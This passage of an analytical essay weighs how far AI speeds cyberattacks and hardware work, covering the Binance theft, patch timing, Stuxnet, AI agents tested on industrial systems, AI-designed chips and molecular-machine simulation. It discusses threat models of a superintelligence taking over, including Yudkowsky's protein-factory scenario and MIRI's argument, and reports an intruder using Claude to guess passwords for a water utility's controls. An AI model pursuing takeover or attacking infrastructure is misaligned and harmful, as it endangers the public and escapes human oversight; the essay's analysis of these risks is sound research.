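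TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency, found that preparations began only 36 hours before the theft. This doesn't necessarily contradict Binance. TRM Labs published its finding before Binance's report and probably saw only the preparations that left a public record, such as creating accounts to receive the money.

### Did AI matter at Binance?

After the theft, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier now" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Security experts interviewed by Bloomberg thought the hackers might be using AI to research targets, look for weaknesses and deceive employees. But Constantin (2026) stresses in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that nobody had confirmed this.

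Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the attack involved a tampered tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an employee account with too much power, and that "none of it required a model". Segal thinks the only new element was that the attackers used one of the victim's AI tools.

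The public evidence favors Segal's argument. Each step has precedents from before language models. The best evidence against it is the speed of the final transfers. A Chainalysis researcher said a computer must have made them, but an ordinary script could have done that too. Zhao was speaking about hacking in general and gave no evidence about this theft. According to Binance, the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, so investigators may never settle the question.

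The attack didn't require AI, but AI could have helped. An AI that could hold convincing interviews could approach hundreds of engineers at once and continue with whoever responded. Each conversation would still take weeks, but the attacker would no longer depend on fooling one particular person. Pindrop, a security company that looks for fraudulent job applicants, told Sabin that North Koreans submitted 1 in 47 applications to its customers this year, up from 1 in 343 last year, and attributed the growth to cheap AI tools. These applicants seek jobs under false names rather than posing as employers, but both schemes require a lot of conversation.

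The victim's AI tool may matter more in the long run. Companies want such tools to search internal documents and operate internal systems, because that makes them useful to employees. An intruder who gains control of one, or impersonates an employee, may be able to ask it for facts that would otherwise take weeks of quiet exploration to find.

A replica could have protected the second engineer. Segal points out that anyone who runs unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine can delete the machine afterwards, even if they noticed nothing wrong.

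### Is the truth about an attack expensive?

Some researchers think security is much harder for AI than programming because it is so difficult to find out what is true. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, give the example of deciding whether a program is malicious without running it. An experienced analyst needs hours to weeks to examine one program in detail, whereas a radiologist labels a scan in at most about 16 minutes. Skilled analysts may still disagree about whether the program is malicious.

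The answers also go out of date, because attackers change their methods to avoid detection and a customer's network changes every day as staff join and machines are added or removed. Simulated data could in principle make up for this, but researchers have often criticised it as unrealistic. These problems affect a coding assistant less, since it can run a test suite and nobody is trying to deceive it.

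This describes the defender's position well, but most of it doesn't apply to the attacker, who usually knows within seconds whether a password works. Raff and colleagues write that analysts face hundreds or thousands of alerts and must decide which are real, while the attacker may need only one attempt to succeed. The paper also acknowledges that malware played a part in fewer than a fifth of attempted breaches, so its main example is narrow.

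The attacker still doesn't know whether anyone has noticed the intrusion, and this is an important gap. Defenders sometimes set up honeypots, which are fake servers or accounts meant only to attract intruders. An attacker who gets into one sees the same sign of success as one who gets into a real server or account. That sign is therefore less reliable than the check for root access in OpenAI's kernel tests, where the machine and the result were both real.

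An attacker can often get around missing information by trying many organisations and pursuing those where what they already know is enough to get in. Suppose that knowledge gives them a 1 in 50 chance of breaking into any particular company. Across 200 such companies, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%.

Google's report describes one attacker who used a customised AI tool between late August and early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for flaws. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* suggests that attackers in general are moving towards methods that rely on public information. Flaws in outside suppliers' software accounted for 2.9% of the break-ins Google Cloud observed in the first half of 2025 and 44.5% in the second half, while the share from weak or missing passwords fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. Most of the software flaws in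 the second half were already known. The figures cover only some of Google's customers, and one or two large campaigns could have caused much of the increase.

Choosing among targets helps a thief who will take anybody's money, or an AI that could use almost anyone's chips. It doesn't help somebody who needs to get into one particular organisation, whose chance of success is still 1 in 50. The 98% figure is also too high if the companies share a security supplier, because the supplier can learn from the first failed attack and protect the others.

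### The race to install patches

Defenders can use AI too, and they already have access to their own systems. A company can give its AI the private code, the network map and the list of passwords that never change, all of which an attacker would have to discover. It can also build a replica of its network and attack that. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an experiment by a member of their group in which attackers had no statistically clear advantage once the defenders used AI as well.

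Finding a flaw doesn't protect an organisation until somebody writes a patch and the organisation installs it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that incident handling and patching, which were designed to run at human speed, will become the bottleneck.

Recent attacks have followed disclosure within days. In late August 2026, attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut print servers when the flaws became public. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a separate campaign hit hundreds of organisations, apparently using exploits written with help from language models. At one organisation, the attackers went from first access to administrator control of the whole network within minutes.

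Organisations have often taken far longer than four days to install a fix. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread by itself in May 2017, disrupted hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. Fifty-nine days earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry used.

To see the effect of such delays, suppose that half of the organisations still needing a patch install it in each fixed period. The table gives the share still exposed when an attack comes.

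| Time for half to install the patch | Attack after 1 day | Attack after 4 days | Attack after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| 7 days | 91% | 67% | 5% |
| 1 day | 50% | 6% | almost none |

Attackers gain little by getting faster if organisations are slow to patch. Cutting their delay from four days to one raises the share of exposed targets only from 91% to 98%. The same cut raises it from 6% to 50% if organisations patch quickly. The speed of AI attackers will therefore matter most once defenders have also sped up, and at present organisations have more room to improve than attackers do. Patches do not help victims of attacks that begin before disclosure, as the first attacks on PaperCut's servers did.

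On the day the Zero Energy result was published, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC wants organisations to install patches within hours and connect fewer of their systems to the internet. Connecting fewer systems also limits what attackers can learn, since they can't probe a server they can't reach.

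A few hours may not be enough to find out whether a patch is safe. Raff and colleagues note that organisations sometimes delay patches deliberately to keep their systems stable. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, the security company where Raff and two of the other researchers work, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An organisation's mixture of old and new software may exist nowhere else, so the supplier can't test the patch on it in advance. The organisation has to test the patch itself, either on a replica or on the real system.

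AI can speed up patching by testing patches on replicas and repairing whatever breaks. But it can't make a hospital or a bank accept the risk or approve an hour of downtime. Computers that control machinery are even harder to patch, because the owner may have to wait months for the plant's next planned shutdown.

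## Stuxnet: a cyberattack that needed a physical test site

Stuxnet was a malicious program that attacked machinery at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, between about 2007 and 2010. The United States and Israel almost certainly created it, though neither has admitted this. The attackers seem to have needed real centrifuges to practise on, which counts against the view that cyber operations are mostly problems of computation.

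A centrifuge separates two forms of uranium by spinning uranium gas in a thin metal tube, the rotor, about a thousand times a second. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers at Natanz connected them in groups of 164, called cascades. Small industrial computers called controllers opened the valves and set the motor speeds. Stuxnet changed the instructions on these controllers.

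In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, describes two versions of Stuxnet. The first, in circulation by 2007, let gas pressure build up in the centrifuges while the control room saw recordings of normal readings. The second appeared in 2009 and changed the speed of the rotors. Both strained the rotors so they would wear out early. Langner thinks the attackers could have wrecked hundreds of machines at once but held back because Iran's engineers would soon have found the cause.

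### Facts that no code contained

The attackers could study the controllers at leisure, because Siemens sold the same models to factories all over the world. But they also needed details specific to Natanz, including how Iran had connected the centrifuges, which controller ran which valves, and what readings the staff considered normal.

Iran's centrifuge design came from a Pakistani smuggling network, so Western intelligence agencies could have learned a lot about the machines outside Iran. But the machines often broke, so Iran invented its own protection system to keep a cascade running when some failed. Langner thinks Iranian engineers worked out an important part of this system between 2003 and 2006. Nobody could have deduced it from the older Pakistani plans. Langner suggests that whoever supplied the details may have had close inside knowledge of the programme.

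Iran revealed some information in official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit to Natanz, which show the screens in the control room, but the first version of Stuxnet already existed by then.

Even a perfect plan of the plant wouldn't have shown when a rotor would break. An engineer can calculate the stress on an ideal rotor, but real rotors differ in balance, wear and tiny flaws in the metal. The attackers' wish for secrecy made this harder. To shorten a rotor's life without being detected, they had to know roughly how much damage each level of stress would do, rather than just a level that would destroy it.

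### The evidence for tests on real centrifuges

In January 2011, Broad, Markoff and Sanger reported in The New York Times (*Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay*) that Israel had tested Stuxnet at Dimona, the complex where it makes fuel for its undeclared nuclear weapons. They wrote that Israel had run centrifuges there that were virtually identical to Iran's. Computerworld's *Israel tested Stuxnet worm says report* adds that the number of centrifuges is unknown.

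Sanger reported in June 2012 that the United States had also tested the program on centrifuges of the same type, which Libya had surrendered. Near the end of George W. Bush's presidency, officials spread the remains of one of these centrifuges on a table in the White House.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, as Reuters' *Israel tested worm linked to Iran atom woes* noted about the first article. The dates are also a problem. Broad and colleagues place the Dimona tests in the two years before January 2011. The first version was already in circulation during that period, so if those dates are right, the tests could have preceded only the second version. The American tests may have been early enough for the first.

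Langner reached a similar conclusion from the code. He argues that the program was too complex to work without thorough tests, and that the testers must have used a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges react quite differently. This argument doesn't depend on anonymous officials, but it does depend on the attackers having been careful. Langner also wrote after the newspaper articles had appeared, so his argument isn't fully independent of them. Together, the evidence makes physical tests very likely, but it doesn't show how many there were or how long they took.

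### Four years of work and a disputed result

The operation began by about 2006 and stayed secret until June 2010, when a Belarusian antivirus company came across the second version of Stuxnet. Two months later, Iran cut the connection to the servers the attackers had used to monitor the program.

Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of about two. *Israel tested Stuxnet on Iran, with US help* (2011), a summary of the newspaper's story, says that Stuxnet apparently shut down a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, suggested about 1,000, or roughly a tenth. Ahmadinejad admitted problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges. Langner warns that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the program reached, and that the breakdowns of 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

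The length of the delay is even less certain. Globes' *NY Times* reports that Stuxnet set back Iran's ability to build a bomb by several years, while Langner estimates two. But Langner accepts that the plant's output of enriched uranium didn't fall much. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in reserve, so it could easily have replaced 1,000. If there was a two-year delay, much of it probably came from engineers' confusion about why their machines kept failing.

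The attackers may have found the effect hard to measure too. Natanz's centrifuges often broke on their own, and Stuxnet hid its damage from Iran by imitating ordinary breakdowns, so even the attackers would have had trouble telling a successful attack from a month with more breakdowns than usual.

### Speed, intensity and control

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay used the Stuxnet case to argue that cyberweapons mainly help countries that are already strong, and help them only a little. Many people had expected these weapons to let weak countries hurt strong ones cheaply. Lindsay argued that building them is so complex, and their effects are so uncertain, that attack is harder and defence easier than people generally think.

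*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) proposes a more general rule, based on Russia's operations against Ukraine. Making a cyber operation faster, more intense in its effects or easier for the attacker to control usually makes it worse in the other two respects. In a summary for Lawfare, Maschmeyer explains that attackers need time to learn how a system works and where its weaknesses are. They also have to stay hidden, because a victim who notices them can change the passwords, patch the flaws and remove the malicious program.

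In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but only after spending at least six months inside the electricity companies' networks. Engineers restored the power within about six hours. NotPetya, a Russian program released in Ukraine in June 2017, did around $10 billion of damage, but it spread to companies worldwide, including some in Russia.

Stuxnet was slow, and the attackers deliberately limited its effects, yet they still lost some control of it. The second version spread to about 100,000 computers worldwide, though it was designed to damage only the equipment at Natanz. Langner notes that the attackers also had no way to remove it from controllers it had already infected.

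Maschmeyer concludes that the trade-off makes cyber operations less useful than people expected, but Healey (2022) objects that this ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trade-off applies to any operation that relies on secretly exploiting a system, and that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks blames much of US Cyber Command's slowness on an organisation built for patient intelligence work. If this is right, some of the delay comes from how people organise the work, and an AI system acting on its own might avoid that delay.

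### What AI could have supplied

More intelligence would have helped with some parts of the Stuxnet operation much more than with others.

| What the attackers needed | Where the answer was | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws and knowledge of the controllers | In products that anyone could buy | A great deal, because the work is mostly reading, programming and cheap tests |
| The layout and settings of Natanz | In the plant and among its staff and contractors | Faster analysis, once someone had obtained the facts |
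| The effect of strain on the rotors | In running centrifuges | Fewer and better-chosen tests |
| A way into the plant | With contractors who had access to it | A better choice of whom to target, but not an earlier visit |

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives an idea of how much labour AI can save. In the summer of 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, which is about 110 times faster than even two weeks. But the researchers were recreating existing attacks, and somebody had already put the facts about the plant into the simulation.

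Saving labour can also reduce the need for information, because facts about a plant go out of date. Suppose an attack relies on 30 settings, each with a hypothetical 1% chance of changing in any month. The chance that all 30 are still correct is 74% after one month and less than 3% after a year. An AI that cut the preparation from a year to a month would therefore make the attack far more likely to work. Stuxnet was exposed to this risk. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, which Langner says would have made the first version useless.

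Maschmeyer's three constraints have different causes. Operations are slow partly because of the labour involved and partly because attackers are missing facts. Attackers lose control mostly because of missing facts, since they can't predict where the damage will spread if they don't know how systems connect. They limit intensity mainly to stay hidden, so this constraint matters less to an attacker who plans to strike only once.

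Stuxnet was also an extreme case. Langner writes that no criminal or terrorist group could build a working copy of a secret enrichment plant, but that many power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few suppliers. An attacker could learn much more about these plants from equipment sold on the open market. Langner concludes that attacks on ordinary infrastructure don't require a government's resources.

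### Stopping a plant without understanding it

An attacker who only wants a plant to stop may not need to know anything about its machinery. In May 2021 a criminal gang locked the files on office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company found no sign that the gang had reached the pipeline's controls. It shut the pipeline down itself to stop the attack from spreading and, according to press reports, because it couldn't bill customers properly. The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and thousands of filling stations ran out of petrol.

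NotPetya halted work at several port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk, because staff could no longer look up where each container was. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped Jaguar Land Rover from making cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that assesses such events, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion.

None of these attackers needed a test site, and they caused far more immediate disruption than Stuxnet did. Their attacks are good evidence that causing physical effects doesn't always require physical knowledge.

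But the attackers had little control over the result. The gang behind the Colonial attack said afterwards that it wanted money, not to cause problems for society, so it probably hadn't planned a fuel shortage. A plant's owner decides when to stop and restart it, and the machines are usually undamaged. An attacker who wants to destroy hard-to-replace equipment, or run a factory for their own purposes, has to understand how the machinery works.

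### AI agents on industrial systems

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers that run machinery. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites security specialists who say that the expertise these systems demand has often discouraged hackers, and that AI is lowering this barrier. Much of that expertise is in manuals, which an AI can read quickly, so lacking it is a different kind of obstacle from lacking private facts about one plant.

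The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three produced a working plan in about 90% of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The models only planned the attacks, and they were given facts that a real attacker would have had to collect. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker ones reasoned badly or refused to help.

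The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models on a simulated industrial system called Cooling Tower. No model had completed it when the institute evaluated GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By mid-May 2026, Claude Mythos had completed it in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

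The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they also moved a robot arm. This is strong evidence that AI can find its way around an unfamiliar industrial network, but weaker evidence that it could design another Stuxnet, because a robot arm is built to move on command and anyone watching can see whether it has moved.

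Mistakes would do more harm in a working plant. Sabin notes that unexpected messages can upset industrial systems, so even a failed attack might interrupt production, which would alert the owner to an intruder who was still exploring. The risk of disruption also makes owners reluctant to test their own defences.

At least one attacker has already used AI to try to reach the controls of a real plant. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that an unknown intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility, between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Claude recognised a server connected to the utility's industrial equipment without having been told anything about such systems. It could look up how the equipment worked in the manufacturer's documentation, but it couldn't look up the password,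 so it tried a list of likely ones. None of them worked, and the attempt to reach the controls failed.

In August 2026, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write programs against Siemens S7 controllers, the family that Stuxnet had targeted. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that the attackers were going after exposed controllers, which are much easier to reach than those at Natanz were.

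## Chips and molecular machines: how far simulation replaces testing

The makers of Stuxnet seem to have needed real centrifuges because nobody could calculate when a rotor would break. But chip designers have good measurements of the parts a new chip will contain, and they can test the chip in simulation for months before a factory makes the first one. Designers of molecular machines, whose moving parts would be single molecules, have few such measurements, and the calculations that could replace them take far too much computing.

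Chips and molecular machines are both hardware, so the argument about takeover would count both as slow steps. How slow each is depends on how far simulation can replace testing.

### Testing a chip before it exists

Engineers don't draw a chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its calculations, one at a time. They write code that describes which numbers the chip stores and how these change at each tick of its clock. They call this register-transfer level (RTL) code. They then:

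- simulate the RTL tick by tick and compare the results with a trusted model of what the chip should do;
- use a program to translate the RTL into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits;
- use another program to arrange the cells and draw the wires between them;
- add up the delays along each path to check that every signal arrives before the next tick;
- check that the layout obeys the factory's rules and still matches the circuit.

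Finally, they send the layout to the factory, a step they call tape-out.

The later checks work because the factory has already measured its transistors. It makes test wafers, records how the transistors behave at different voltages and temperatures, and gives customers the results in a process design kit. Designers can reuse these measurements for every new design, so their own problem is mostly computational.

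Checking that a chip design works, which the industry calls verification, is still hard. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, far too many to try. Simulation is also slow. At 1,000 clock ticks per second, a plausible speed for a large design, simulating one second of a 1.5-gigahertz chip takes 17 days. Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*.

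Some mistakes get through anyway. In 1994 customers learned that Intel's Pentium processor occasionally made errors in division, because a table inside the chip lacked a few entries. The mistake cost Intel $475 million. The design files contained everything needed to find it, but Intel's tests had missed it.

### Few chips work first time

If the first chips have a serious fault, the engineers correct the design and pay for another manufacturing run, or respin. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says that a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and puts the total cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million, over 18 to 36 months.

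Each run also takes months. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which runs language models, went to the factory in November 2025 (Peddie, *OpenAI's Jalapeño*). Samples were running in the laboratory by 24 June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), so the wait was at most about seven months.

The software company Siemens regularly surveys engineers about first-silicon success, which means that a project needed only one manufacturing run before production.

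| Survey | Share of projects with first-silicon success |
|---|---|
| Average over about 20 years | about 30% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The first two figures come from an earlier Siemens report, and the last two from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. The 2026 survey included 320 people who work on this kind of chip, so 5% is only about 16 of them. The margin of error on that 5% is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the fall from 14.4% is probably not due to chance alone.

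The longer trend is less certain. According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, Siemens recruited participants from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024, so results before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. More of the recent participants also work on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to get right.

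Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. He says that logic errors are still the most prominent cause, often because someone misunderstood a specification or the specification changed. Siemens also lists firmware (the software built into a chip), security, power and timing as causes.

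Most of these failures don't come from ignorance about transistors. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which every block passes its tests and the software starts up correctly, but the finished product fails because of how the parts interact. Engineers could in principle find many of these faults by simulating the whole system for long enough. But the manufactured chip does in one second what takes the simulator above 17 days, so engineers manufacture chips partly to run tests that would take too long to simulate.

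### What AI agents have designed

AI agents suit the early stages of chip design for the same reasons they suit work on the Linux kernel. The design is a set of text files, and the agent can check whether it works by running a simulator.

Krishna and colleagues work for Verkor, a company that sells a chip-design agent called Design Conductor. In March 2026 they reported that the agent had turned a 219-word list of requirements into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours, without human help. It checked its work against Spike, a program that simulates processors of the same family. In one test, the third number the new processor stored was wrong. The agent traced the fault to an instruction that the processor should have discarded after jumping to another part of the program.

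The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer would probably have avoided. It once assumed that code with fewer dependent lines would make a faster circuit, as if the code were ordinary software. It corrected the design after timing reports showed this was wrong. Easy testing made up for the agent's weak understanding but required extra computing. Krishna and colleagues still think experienced people will need to guide such systems.

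The processor reached 1.48 gigahertz, a little below the target of 1.6, and is about as fast as a cheap laptop processor from 2011. The agent used ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a modern factory's process but doesn't belong to any real factory, so nobody could manufacture the chip without redoing much of the layout.

Other agents have gone from a human specification to working hardware. In August 2026 Architect Labs, a Californian start-up, announced that its system had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two engineers. Redwood hasn't been manufactured yet and runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a file. Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports that the FPGA version runs at 250 megahertz, and that the company projects from measurements on the FPGA that a manufactured Redwood would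 do 3.4 times as much work per watt as an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano.

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a person set the goals, suggested directions and decided when to stop, while agents wrote the code, tested it on an FPGA and used the measured speed to choose the next change. An FPGA provides real measurements without a manufacturing run, but it can't show how fast or efficient the final chip will be.

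In November, a start-up presented Frostbite, a processor whose architecture AI agents had designed from scratch. In tests before manufacture, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor core, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026). The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 programs that AI hadn't tuned for it.

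People had more control over the designs that have reached a factory.

| Design | What AI did | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|
| Verkor's processor | The whole design, from 219 words | Simulation |
| Frostbite | The whole architecture | Tests before manufacture |
| Redwood | Design and verification, from a human specification | FPGA |
| Eleven competition designs | Helped students and engineers to write and revise code | Checks on the layout before manufacture |
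| Jalapeño | Helped a large team with parts of the work | Manufactured chips |

*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes the competition that produced the eleven designs. Students finished two of them, and mentors and professional engineers finished the other nine. The paper stresses that the language model didn't design a correct chip by itself, because simulators and physical checks decided which versions were acceptable. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) is a case study of a chip design in actual use. It reports finding no earlier AI-written design that had reached actual use and had a record of its performance over time.

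Jalapeño, an AI inference chip, is the best evidence about a large commercial chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that manufactured chips did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems used for comparison. OpenAI's models helped explore designs, shorten verification and improve the arithmetic circuits.

OpenAI says the team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) specifies that this period starts with the first RTL code. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring, which is still very fast. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and OpenAI's partner, Broadcom, is very experienced at making such chips.

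If AI had done those 16 months of work instantly, the wait for samples would still have taken up to seven months, and the project would have been at least 3.3 times faster overall.

Chips haven't become more likely to work first time as AI tools have spread. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 people in the full survey used AI for verification beyond trials, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. First-silicon success fell over the same period, but chips also became more complicated, so we can't tell from this whether the tools help.

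Suppose a chip needs 18 months of design and three manufacturing runs of five months each, or 33 months in all. Designing 100 times faster cuts the total to just over 15 months. If better verification also makes the first run succeed, the total falls to about five months. In the model from the first section, this means r, the factor by which better thinking reduces the number of tests, is three. It can't go higher in this example because somebody has to make the chip at least once.

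The limit is only three because engineers already have most of the possible gain from r. On a large project, they find thousands of faults in simulation. If manufacturing were the only way to test a chip, each of these faults might add another five months.

### The equation is known but too expensive to solve

Living cells are full of molecular machines, and chemists have made simple molecular motors. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed much more ambitious machines, including tiny factories that would build stiff, diamond-like structures by placing atoms exactly where the design requires.

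Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this idea in 2022 to illustrate how a superintelligence might defeat humanity. In his scenario, an AI orders custom proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a primitive molecular factory, which builds better machines. Critics call this a "one-shot" plan because each stage has to work on the first attempt, or almost the first, with hardly any experiments beforehand.

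The strongest objection comes from computational physics. Since 1926, physicists have known the Schrödinger equation, which governs how electrons hold atoms together, and a superintelligence could look it up. But solving it exactly for more than a few particles is infeasible.

This is because each electron repels all the others, so the equation has to account for every combination of their positions. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. A unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. That gives 1,000^28, or 10^84, combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

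Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), tracks only how densely electrons fill each part of space. A more accurate method, GW, models the electrons' effects on one another in more detail. For N electrons, computing time grows as N³ for the usual version of DFT and as N⁴ for GW. The table starts from an illustrative figure of one minute for a DFT calculation with 100 electrons on a 128-core computer.

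| Method | 100 electrons | 1,000 electrons | 10,000 electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT (N³) | 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| GW (N⁴) | 100 minutes | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Chemists usually treat CCSD(T) as the standard of accuracy for small molecules, but its computing time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size. A calculation that takes one hour would take about 1,100 years for a molecule ten times bigger.

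Even the slower methods can get a semiconductor's band gap wrong. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and it determines the colour of an LED. The simplest version of DFT often gives half the true value or less. In a 2006 comparison by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, a full GW calculation came much closer but was still off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Someone with a crystal of the material can measure the gap in an afternoon by shining light on it.

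A machine also moves, so simulating it takes many calculations. Simulations of moving atoms usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). If each step took a minute to compute, simulating one microsecond would take 1,900 years.

This is an example of computational hardness. For an ideal crystal, no information is missing, because the atoms and the equation determine the answer. But measuring the answer in an experiment is far easier than computing it, much as training a language model is usually the only practical way to learn its score. For a real sample, some information is missing too, because the band gap also depends on impurities, temperature and pressure, which nobody can deduce from the equation.

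Imperfect simulations can still reduce the number of experiments. Chemists with 1,000 candidate materials can use a quick, rough simulation to reject most of them and a slower one to reject most of the rest, then make and test the few that remain. If ten remain, r is 100, but the chemists still have to run those last experiments.

### Could AI find a better approximation?

The times in the table reflect today's methods rather than fundamental limits. Some versions of CCSD(T) save much time by treating distant electrons approximately, and they work well for many molecules. Theorists have shown that the general problem is hard in the worst cases, even for quantum computers, but an engineer can choose easier cases. A superintelligence might well find approximations that physicists have missed.

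AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the obvious precedent. Before it appeared, many people thought reliable predictions were a long way off. Calculating the shapes exactly is as intractable as any problem in this section, but AlphaFold learned patterns that made that unnecessary.

However, it learned them from well over 100,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured over several decades. Nobody has a similar collection for diamond-like machine parts. An AI could train on calculated examples instead, and researchers have done this successfully for ordinary small molecules. But the most accurate calculations cover only small systems, and the faster ones contain the errors that the AI is supposed to remove. For example, the simplest DFT leaves out most of the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, which matters a lot when two molecular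 parts slide past each other. Chemists have added corrections, partly fitted to known cases. Without experiments on the new parts, it would be hard to tell whether those corrections still applied.

Optimists and sceptics about AI seem to disagree mainly about how much existing data can reveal about molecular machines. Optimists think the data contain many more clues than people have noticed, while sceptics think a superintelligence would soon exhaust them because the field has so few measurements. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody has tried using a superintelligence to design such a machine.

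### MIRI's reply

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* is MIRI's general answer to such objections. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

MIRI accepts that even a very fast thinker sometimes has to wait for results, as Amdahl's law implies. But it argues that better thinking can reduce the need for experiments, and lists six ways to do this. The table compares them with chips and molecular machines.

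| MIRI's suggestion | Effect | Chips | Molecular machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realise that existing data already contain the answer | Fewer tests | Simulation based on the factory's measurements | Few relevant measurements exist |
| Find a faster test that is about as reliable | Shorter waits | Trying the design on an FPGA | Testing one part instead of the whole machine |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests at once | Fewer tests in sequence | Thousands of simulations in parallel | Making many variants of a molecule together |
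| Combine several tests and untangle the results | Fewer tests | Many experimental circuits on one test chip | Possible, but a failure could have many causes |
| Build devices that run experiments faster | Shorter waits | Special computers that imitate a chip | Automated laboratories |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | Few tests or none | Spare circuits, and features that software can switch off | Spare parts and safety margins, once some parts work |

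Chip designers already use all six suggestions, which is good evidence that the list is realistic. Some of the suggestions shorten L, the wait for each test, rather than changing r, so r alone doesn't capture MIRI's argument. The first suggestion helps chip designers most, but it depends on measurements that factories spent years making. Molecular machines currently have the least to gain from it.

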